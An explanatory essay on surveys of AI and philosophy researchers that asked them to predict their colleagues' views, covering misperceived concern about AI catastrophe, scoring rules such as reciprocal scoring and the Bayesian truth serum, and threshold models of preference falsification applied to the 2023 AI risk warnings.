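The vague wording is less of a problem for the comparison between guesses and answers than for the 36% itself, because respondents were guessing how others would answer the same statement they had just answered. It would still distort the comparison if respondents misjudged how others read the statement. A researcher who takes "plausible" to mean "possible", and wrongly assumes that everyone else does too, will guess too high even if she knows exactly what her colleagues think about AI.

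Michael and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the answers probably reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A respondent might agree with a statement to push back against what he sees as the received wisdom, or disagree because he associates it with a camp he dislikes. They argue that such signaling should affect respondents' guesses about their peers' answers as much as the answers themselves, so comparing the two still works.

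The survey tests whether researchers can predict one another's survey answers. Suppose that half of the respondents privately thought a catastrophe was plausible, but more than a quarter of those ticked "disagree" because they didn't want to side with people they considered cranks, even anonymously. The survey would then record 36%. If their colleagues had heard the same reluctance in conversation and guessed 37%, the measured misperception gap would be one point, even though everyone was underestimating the true level of concern by 13 points. The survey promised anonymity and made email addresses optional, which should have reduced this kind of misreporting. Like the other anonymous surveys, it didn't measure the falsification gap.

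The respondents may also be unrepresentative of the field. More than three-quarters used Twitter to follow the field, and Twitter was also the most common way they heard about the survey. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. People from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of the sample, compared with 26% of the membership. Almost three-quarters of respondents worked or studied at universities.

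Respondents were guessing about all 6,300 or so active researchers, but Michael and colleagues could only check the guesses against the 327 who replied. A guess of 37% would be far too high if the true share across the field was 25%, and far too low if it was 50%. Agreement did differ between groups, at 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting the results, partly because they had so few respondents from Asia that giving each of them more weight would mostly have magnified noise.

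Recruiting through Twitter could have made the respondents look better informed about their colleagues' views than the field as a whole. Respondents who also learn what their colleagues think from Twitter are partly guessing the opinions of people they read every day. Michael and colleagues reply that much of the field's public discussion took place there, so its users' beliefs about one another are worth knowing even if they aren't typical. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it doesn't show how well a researcher in Beijing or Bangalore who never used the site would have guessed.

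### Philosophers guessing about philosophers

The NLP survey copied its design from a survey of philosophers. In late 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked the staff of 99 leading philosophy departments for their views on 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports that 931 of the 1,972 replied, or 47%. Afterwards, 216 members of the same target group tried to predict the results, typing in percentages instead of choosing from ranges.

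Bourget and Chalmers explain why such guesses matter. They think a field's received wisdom, the views that people can take for granted without arguing for them, is more likely to be what most members believe most members hold than what most members actually hold. They imagine a philosopher who leaves her best argument out of an article because she thinks most of her colleagues reject one of its premises. If in fact most accept it, the article is weaker by her own standards and nobody has learned anything. The preprint of the NLP survey raises a similar concern about early-career researchers, who may avoid a topic they consider important because they assume reviewers won't value it.

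The philosophers guessed badly. Individual guesses missed by 14.8 points on average, about the difference between an even split and one of 65 to 35. (This isn't directly comparable with the figures for NLP researchers, whose bands added some error.) Averaging didn't always help, either:

| View | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism | 67% | 87% |
| There is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths | 50% | 71% |
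| Atheism | 76% | 83% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |
| Naturalism | 67% | 66% |

On four of the 30 questions, the philosophers were wrong about which view led. On five, including naturalism, their average guess was within 1.2 points of the actual figure. On most of the others, they identified the majority view but underestimated its support, by as much as 21 points.

Philosophers underestimated their colleagues' support for scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is, by 20 points. That is more than language researchers underestimated support for any view about AI's effects on the world. Philosophers have no need to hide their scientific realism, because no department would punish them for it. So even a 20-point gap about catastrophic risk wouldn't be enough to show that researchers are hiding their concern.

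The philosophers also slightly underestimated how many people shared their own views, by 2.5 points on average, and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. This is the reverse of the false consensus effect. It may have arisen because the philosophers underestimated most majorities, and most people hold majority views, almost by definition. It could also mean that philosophers feel more embattled than they are.

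Neither survey gave respondents a particular incentive to guess well. Bourget and Chalmers say in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered offering a prize for the most accurate predictions, but decided against it because it might have encouraged people to guess when they had no idea. Respondents to the NLP survey chose a charity to receive $10 regardless of how well they guessed.

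### What researchers thought of the people who worried

Machine learning researchers can also misjudge what worried people believe, or think that only a few eccentrics are worried. The earliest evidence comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which asked how far people's concerns come from misunderstanding AI research. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reports that most of the 118 researchers who answered thought the concerns came largely from misunderstandings.

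In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 respondents described the misunderstandings. The most common complaint, from 13 people, was that worriers underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven objected to the idea that AI will control or come into conflict with people, and ten said that worriers overestimate what current systems can do. Seven blamed fiction and five blamed poor reporting.

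Grace, who is worried about AI herself, took the technical complaints seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. (Events since then have fit her original view better.) But she also suspected that the researchers misunderstood the disagreement. Many of them, she thought, assume you shouldn't worry about something decades before it is likely to happen. So when they meet someone who is worried, they assume that person expects dangerous AI soon, and they argue against a forecast the person never made.

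The question was also very broad. Grace points out that "people's concerns" covers both Stuart Russell's argument about giving machines incomplete goals and newspaper stories about killer robots. Grace also notes that researchers who blamed misunderstandings weren't necessarily unconcerned. They could dismiss the newspaper stories and still share some of Russell's concern, and about two-thirds of those surveyed called the problem Russell describes at least moderately important.

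But their colleagues could easily have drawn that conclusion. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance of AI turning out extremely badly, the median answer in 2016, and spend every conference dinner complaining about Terminator pictures in the press. The others at the table would probably think she was unconcerned. They would be misreading her, even though she had said only what she thinks, because what prompts her to speak is other people's exaggeration.

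In the same survey, AI Impacts asked something close to a prediction question, though about timing and not risk: how much researchers disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. More than half said "not much", even though the forecasts varied widely. For instance, the combined forecast of researchers who had studied in Asia was 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. Like the students at Princeton, the researchers seem to have underestimated how much their peers' opinions varied. But "not much" is vague, and someone whose forecast differs from the typical one by 15 years may consider that close enough when the subject is so uncertain.

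AI Impacts presented its survey results as a check on impressions of this kind. It said that public remarks alone couldn't show whether the growing number of worried researchers was "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". Its results suggested that concern extended beyond the researchers who had voiced it. Six years later, the NLP survey found that about a third of researchers were worried and that their colleagues had, on average, guessed this share correctly, which fits neither description well.

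### No repeat since 2022

Since June 2022, researchers have had many reasons to change their opinions and their impressions of one another, including ChatGPT and the extinction statement. If the public warnings persuaded many researchers, but researchers' impressions of their peers haven't changed since 2022, then concern is now more common than they suppose. The warnings could also have had the opposite effect, if a few famous scientists on television convinced everybody that most researchers are frightened when they aren't.

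No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked machine learning researchers to predict how concerned their colleagues are about AI risk. Newer surveys have put prediction questions to the AI safety community, which is much smaller and faces different pressures, while recent surveys of the wider field have asked people only for their own views. The NLP Community Metasurvey is therefore still the best direct evidence, although it covers one branch of machine learning and is more than four years old.

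Field could have repeated the test and measured the misperception gap in 2025 by adding one question to his survey, asking what percentage of the other experts would say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

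## Whether safety researchers and forecasters misjudge one another

Members of the AI safety community have made clearer mistakes about their colleagues' views than language researchers made about concern over catastrophe. In most cases, they overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on two surveys from spring 2024. About 125 people responded to the survey of researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. About 250 responded to the survey of effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause.

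AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, recruited nearly all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated each statement twice on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first with the opening "I think" and later with "I think the community believes".

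Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues generally did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrived than they expected one another to be, though they generally didn't think current research was on track to solve the problem. And they wrongly thought their colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable.

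AI has advanced so much since early 2024 that the forecasts made then are no guide to when safety researchers now expect AGI. The mistake about colleagues' views is still informative, because it concerned what other people thought at the time.

Respondents to AE Studio's survey overestimated their colleagues' pessimism about timelines and progress, whereas hidden fear would have led them to underestimate it. Social rewards for pessimism could produce this error by making pessimistic colleagues more noticeable. But AE Studio didn't ask respondents to predict their colleagues' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, so the survey doesn't show whether they misjudge those too.

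The alignment researchers did correctly predict that their colleagues would be most enthusiastic about testing what models can do and about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and least enthusiastic about theory. Researchers can see what their field works on fairly easily from papers, grants and job adverts, but it is harder for them to see how soon their colleagues expect advanced AI.

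The effective altruists rated the promise of work on AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but they predicted an average community rating of 4.43. About a quarter agreed that causes focused on the long-term future should be the movement's main priority, while more than 40% predicted that the community would agree. AE Studio notes that the movement's funding was closer to these predictions than to people's actual opinions. Respondents may have inferred what their peers thought from where the money went.

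These results are better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their size. Suppose 45 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years, and all 100 believe that 55 do. If they estimated the percentage, the misperception gap would be 10 points. If they instead used an agreement scale to say what "the community as a whole" believes, all 100 might tick "somewhat agree", because each thinks a majority agrees. A chart would then show 45% agreeing and 100% predicting agreement, which looks like a much larger error.

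AE Studio also describes the mispredictions as a false consensus effect, but these respondents mostly assumed that others differed from them.

### Who counts as the community

One reader who quit the alignment survey partway through argued that it was too long for busy people and that its respondents were probably more junior than the term "alignment researchers" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done such work for more than a year. Respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This shows that most were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

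The choice of charities also suggests that the sample was uneven. Of the 93 donations that the company lists from the alignment survey, 37 went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One respondent said he had heard about the survey on the camp's message board and filled it in largely for the donation. He also found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

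If experienced researchers hold different views from newcomers, the respondents might have been right about the wider field and wrong only about the people who answered. The company says its main results hold when it filters the data by experience. This is somewhat reassuring, but filtering can't account for the views of senior researchers who didn't respond.

The dispute over the effective altruists was sharper. Researchers who ran a much larger survey of the movement objected that its most engaged members rank AI risk among their top priorities. Among more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations, AI risk and pandemic prevention ranked above global poverty and animal welfare. If those figures describe the movement better, the prediction of 4.43 may have been closer to the truth than the smaller survey's result of 3.84. The two surveys measured different things,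 however, since a person can call every cause "promising" and still rank some above others. The smaller survey's designers conceded that the larger one was a better guide to priorities, and they changed a headline that had called effective altruists "lukewarm".

### Predictions before the results

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, including staff of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied.

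About six days before publishing the answers, he described the survey on the EA Forum and invited readers to predict them. One reader gave a detailed forecast for the question about too little research:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | 14% | 30% |
| Median of all answers | 6% | 20% |
| Average among MIRI staff | 40% | 70% |
| Average among people at the other organisations | 7% | 19% |

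Two other readers also guessed too low. One predicted averages of about 20% for both questions, but the actual averages were 30% and 40%. The other assumed that the typical respondent was less worried than he was. He predicted a median of 10% for the question about research, but the true median was 20%, the same as his own answer.

Bensinger, by contrast, had guessed too high. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on something close to his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. He worked among people who gave very high numbers, and he expected more agreement elsewhere than he found. The reader who made the detailed forecast guessed too low, and his own estimate of the chance was only 4%. Both errors fit false consensus, but a handful of volunteers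 on a forum can't establish a pattern.

It is also unclear whether the survey accurately measured the views they were trying to predict. Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, five worked at MIRI. Another survey at about the same time had 75 respondents, and only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. It asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, which should if anything have produced higher answers, but the average was 23% and the median 10%. The answers may have been lower because the list of probabilities to choose from had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

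Bensinger's results also prompted a discussion of preference falsification. One reader compared them with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public, and found they would rank around fourth highest. Another suggested that people give lower estimates in public to avoid seeming weird. In conversation, he had caught himself giving unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive soon when he thought high ones would put people off. But three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, and fear of speaking publicly can't easily explain that.

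### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Neither survey rewarded people for predicting well. Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy by comparing forecasts with events, but this fails for extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to a firm asking an employee whether it will go bankrupt next quarter and paying for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the employee does best to say that the risk is zero.

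In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward forecasters before the outcome is known. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100.

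The hope is that people can best predict a careful forecaster's answer by forecasting carefully themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who made forecasts a few weeks ahead on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They offered some participants prizes for matching the real outcomes and others for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The median score on the main measure, where lower is better, was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for those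 rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group.

Those results are encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants weren't predicting people like themselves. They had good reason to think that superforecasters would be close to the truth. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if two groups of equally uncertain people had to predict each other.

The method's best-known use on AI risk was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its design followed the reasoning in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which recommends pairing questions about the distant future with questions about what other forecasters will say. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of other superforecasters and of experts. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster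 put it at 0.38%.

The people who best predicted what others would say were less worried about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters in the most accurate fifth at predicting others put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who know what others will say plausibly understand the opposing arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

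But false consensus could produce the same pattern even if unworried forecasters understood other people no better than worried ones did. Suppose the true median is 1% and all forecasters assume others agree with them. Someone who believes 1% predicts the median perfectly, someone who believes 0.1% misses by less than a point, and someone who believes 30% misses by 29 points. The unworried forecasters look like better judges of other people only because most of the group is unworried.

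### Rewarding a shared mistake

Reciprocal scoring can also reward forecasters for repeating an opinion that none of them holds. If all 20 people on two teams of ten privately put the chance of extinction at 5%, but each thinks the other forecasters put it at 1%, both teams could score well by forecasting 1%.

1. To win the prize, each forecaster has to match the other team's median. She expects it to be 1%, so she submits 1%.
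2. Both medians come out at 1%, and all 20 people collect the full prize. Anyone who had submitted 5% would have missed by four points and earned less.
3. The organisers publish 1% as the judgement of 20 careful forecasters.
4. In the next round everyone has fresh evidence that the others believe 1%, and submits it again.

Here the scoring rule has caused preference falsification, yet an observer who compared the predictions with the submissions would find no error. The tournament reduced this danger by collecting people's own forecasts separately. In the example, those forecasts would still be 5%, as long as nobody adjusted her own to match the others.

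Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters rewarded for matching one another can settle on an answer that took little or no work. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could settle on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

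Pluralistic ignorance violates that last condition, because hard-working forecasters can reach the same answer and still expect the others to reach a different one. Karger and colleagues say that when forecasters are chosen for their strong records, it is unwise for them to assume the others are biased. That is persuasive for questions about next month's oil price, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. A forecaster might reasonably think that others who are excellent at short-term questions have underestimated the risk of extinction.

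Their mathematical model includes one source of protection, since forecasters may care about the truth as well as the prize. If the truth has weight *α* and the prize has weight *π*, the best forecast to submit is

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected forecast of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

In their model a forecaster expects the others, on average, to reach her own best estimate, so the two parts never conflict. In the example they do. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, someone who believes 5% and expects 1% from the others will submit (5 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 2%. Everyone else does the same, so the next round starts from 2%:

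| Round | Own estimate | Expected from others | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 2.75% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.75% | 3.31% |
| 4 | 5% | 3.31% | 3.73% |

With enough rounds, the answers climb back towards 5%, because each round shows forecasters that the others are a little more worried than they expected. If forecasters care only about the prize, the answers stay at 1% forever. After a single round, the published figure would be 2%, well below what anyone believes. The recovery also depends on forecasters continuing to believe 5% while seeing lower numbers from people they respect. If they treat those numbers as evidence and lower their own estimates, the group may settle below 5%.

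### A share of votes reported as a chance

A dispute in November 2025 showed how easily readers can mistake a prediction about colleagues for a belief about the world. It concerned the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of more than 300 experts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's early results, at first gave the average expert's view as a 28% chance of slow AI progress and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer.

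Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts were therefore predicting each scenario's share of votes, not its chance of happening. Similarly, an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

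Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree about whether it has. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% could answer 100%, the most likely outcome, or 51%, the average of the possible outcomes. The better answer is 51% if forecasts are scored by squared error, and 100% if they are scored by absolute error.

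titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through several versions of the problem for AI. It can make an unlikely scenario look much likelier than a forecaster believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because the scenarios are open to interpretation. On average she expects

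0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

of the panel to choose "rapid". Her answer is almost the same as the published 23%, although she thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely as that.

Some panellists probably misread the question. One of them, the forecaster David Mathers, admitted during an argument about the results that he had. titotal notes that the question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to predict.

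The institute corrected the wording in early December 2025, and its researchers defended the design. They said a direct question would have no agreed answer to score because people can disagree about which scenario has come true, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger added that asking about the panel reduces the influence of a stubborn member who will say "rapid" whatever happens. But someone who expects half the panel to vote "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panel will vote at random. titotal recommends asking people directly what they expect and adding a separate question to score. That would also separate each person's own view from what they think their peers believe. Nobody can check whether the panel's members have misjudged one another until they vote in 2030.

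### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, another way to reward honesty without knowing the truth. As Lehmann describes it, each respondent gives an answer and then predicts how everyone else will answer. The scoring favours answers that are more common than people predicted.

The main part of the score, the information term, is the natural logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. Three results from the 2022 survey of language researchers show how it works:

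| Statement, for people who agreed | Actual share | Average guess | Information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% | ln(73/57) = +0.25 |
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | ln(17/47) = −1.02 |
| AI decisions could cause a catastrophe | 36% | 37% | ln(36/37) = −0.03 |

These scores are approximate because Prelec's formula uses the geometric mean of the guesses, not the ordinary average. If half the respondents had guessed 20% for scaling and the other half 74%, the ordinary average would be 47%, but the geometric mean would be √(20 × 74), or about 38%, and the score would be −0.82. A single guess of zero would make the geometric mean zero and leave the score undefined.

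The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions, so respondents have a reason to think about those too.

Rewarding surprisingly common answers should encourage honesty, rather than just unusual answers, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. For example, everyone in a large field might know that either 60% or 20% of researchers are worried about catastrophe, and start out thinking the two equally likely. A worried researcher would treat her own worry as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, she would give it a 75% chance, so she would expect 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the field to be worried. An unworried researcher, reasoning the same way, would expect about 33%.

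She therefore expects worry to be more common than the average prediction, because the unworried researchers lower that average. If everyone else answers honestly, her expected information score is about +0.11 for saying that she is worried and −0.19 for saying that she isn't. She can expect to score higher by answering honestly, even though she doesn't know which figure is right.

In a group with pluralistic ignorance, Bayesian truth serum rewards opinions that are more common than people think. If 60 of a department's 100 researchers are worried about AI risk, but the average guess is that 25 are, each worried researcher scores about ln(60/25) = +0.88 when they all answer honestly. Reciprocal scoring would instead reward them for predicting 25.

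But they wouldn't expect that reward. A worried researcher who thinks that 25 are worried, and that her colleagues all think so too, expects ln(25/25) = 0 for admitting her worry and ln(75/75) = 0 for denying it. The serum gives her no reason to be honest, so even a slight fear of exposure could lead her to deny it. She would expect a reward only if she knew that her colleagues were underestimating the worry in the department, and then she wouldn't be making the same mistake herself.

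Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for eliciting honest answers that can't be checked, and doesn't yet recommend using them, because most are hard to understand and the evidence that they work is weak. Respondents can also earn at least as much by coordinating on a false answer as by telling the truth. The Bayesian truth serum, one such method, assumes that people start from the same beliefs, but published data show that they often don't.

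In most tests of the serum, experimenters don't explain the formula. They just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, and this often works. In one experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77% on average. Those told that honesty would pay said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and warns that what people are told may be untrue, since honesty is sure to pay best only if everyone else is honest and the serum's other assumptions hold.

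## What happened when researchers spoke openly

Prelec's scoring rule is meant to draw out hidden opinions with rewards. Sometimes a person states such an opinion publicly without a reward, and others can then see who follows. Several prominent AI researchers have warned of catastrophe under their own names since 2023. If many of their colleagues had been hiding the same worry, a few early speakers could have led many others to speak up, most of them saying they had been worried for years.

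### Kuran's theory of sudden change

Timur Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions that seem inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that both the CIA and Khomeini misjudged the Shah's position because so many Iranians hid their opposition from the government and from one another.

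In Kuran's model, a person deciding what to say in public weighs the rewards and punishments that others give for a stated view (reputation) and their own dislike of saying what they don't believe (integrity). Kuran leaves out how much the person wants the government to fall, since one voice hardly affects whether it does. His 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, does include the outcome. According to Cass Sunstein's review in *The New Republic*, it describes people as weighing "intrinsic", "reputational" and "expressive" utility, which are roughly the outcome, their standing and the value of speaking truthfully.

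Leaving out the outcome makes sense for a shopkeeper in Tehran, but less so for a Turing Award winner, who may reasonably think his warning could change what governments do.

Each person weighs reputation against integrity, and so has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. Suppose a worried researcher would lose 5 points of reputation by being the first in her department to say so, and one point less for each colleague who has already spoken. If she keeps quiet, she loses 2.5 points of self-respect. After two colleagues have spoken, she would still lose 3 points by speaking, so she stays quiet. After three, she would lose only 2, so she speaks, which makes her threshold three.

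An unworried colleague would lose 2.5 points of self-respect by pretending to be worried. Once more than five people have spoken, sounding worried starts to earn approval. After eight, the approval is worth 3 points, so he joins in. Kuran thought that successful revolutions attract many such people. Some of the Iranians who marched against the Shah had done very well under his rule.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. He argues that by hiding their hostility to the regimes, East Europeans misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, he arranged for a survey to ask East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

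### Ten researchers and a missing second speaker

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. The example works just as well with ten researchers who might say publicly that they are worried about AI.

In department A, the ten researchers have thresholds from 0 to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks regardless. That is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak, the two of them are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. Department B is identical except that the second researcher has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first researcher speaks, but everyone else needs at least two colleagues to speak first, so nobody follows.

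| Department | Thresholds | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B, after speaking becomes slightly safer | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

Granovetter imagines that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker break a window, although the two crowds are almost the same. A journalist visiting the two departments would probably report an alarmed profession at one and a lone crank at the other.

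Researchers' public silence is weak evidence of what they privately think. In department B, anywhere from one to ten researchers could be worried, and the visitor would still hear only one say so. Public outcry can also mislead, because the last few people to speak in department A may be unworried and have joined for the approval, like the unworried colleague.

In the third row of the table, speaking has become slightly safer in department B, perhaps because a famous scientist has spoken or an employer has dropped a rule. Everyone's threshold falls by one, except the first researcher's, which is already zero. All ten now speak, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

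However, thresholds can explain almost anything after the event, because we can infer a gap in them if researchers stay quiet and no gap if they all speak at once. Nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds in advance. But the theory suggests that the first to speak should be those with the least to lose, such as people who are retiring or leaving the industry. Granovetter made a similar prediction about teachers, expecting those without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than those with it.

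### How to tell a hidden view from a new one

A wave of warnings can have several causes, and each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What speakers say about their past views | What older records contain | What happened just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released falsification | They had long thought so but didn't dare say it | Worry in private, silence or reassurance in public | Speaking became safer |
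| Changed minds | They used to disagree, and can say roughly when they stopped | Sincere doubt, in private as well as in public | New evidence appeared |
| Imitation | They follow the judgement or example of others | Little sign of a settled view | A respected person spoke |
| Views already public | They have been saying it for years | The same view, under their own names | Outsiders began to listen |

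To illustrate how people talk once they stop falsifying their preferences, Sunstein recalls people telling him that they had never liked diversity programmes and adding, "Of course I couldn't say so until now." If researchers had been hiding their worry about AI risk, many should have made similar remarks soon after speaking became safer.

When a researcher says "I had long thought so", the remark is weak evidence on its own. Kuran warns that after a successful revolution, people exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old government. Suppose that 90% of people who had held a view for years would say so afterwards, but so would 60% of recent converts. An observer who starts out thinking long-time believers and recent converts equally likely should give the claim a 60% chance of being true, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Admitting to a recent change of mind is more informative. If everyone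 who doesn't claim a long-held view admits to a recent change, 10% of long-time believers and 40% of converts would do so, and the admission has an 80% chance of being true, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

Iranians who claimed to have always hated the Shah looked brave, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their past opposition. AI researchers may have the opposite incentive. A researcher who admits to having expected catastrophe for twenty years will have to explain why he kept building the technology, so he might prefer to say that he only recently became worried. Records from before the warning are therefore better evidence than either kind of recollection.

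Imitation can also be sincere. In a review of Kuran's book, Rasmusen (1998) describes a group in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's knowledge, not out of fear. He complains that Kuran never fully connected this deference with his three kinds of utility. A researcher who becomes more worried because Geoffrey Hinton is worried has changed her mind, but her warning adds little independent evidence. A statement signed by Hinton and 50 people who defer to him could represent only one person's assessment.

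### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google after about ten years. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views.

He also gave technical reasons for the switch. GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, which suggested to him that it might have a better way of learning. Copies of a digital model can also share whatever each one learns, which people can't do.

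A 2015 New Yorker article supports his account. He said then that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, but he was already gloomy about what it would mean and doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones. Asked why he did the research anyway, he replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So his unease was already public, and in 2023 he changed his forecast of when the danger would arrive more than his opinion of how serious it would be.

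Hinton also held something back. He told the Times that he hadn't signed either of two open letters about AI that spring because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies until he had resigned. On Twitter, he wrote that he had left so he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. His silence seems to have lasted weeks or months rather than decades. He also kept quiet out of consideration, not fear, since at 75 and with a Turing Award he had little reason to worry about his career.

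Bengio also dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT came out. The two most famous converts of 2023 are therefore poor examples of preference falsification, except perhaps in the last few weeks before they spoke.

### A sentence for hundreds of people to sign

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after Hinton's announcement, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

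The organisers wrote the statement to solve the problem Kuran describes. They say in its preface that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it.

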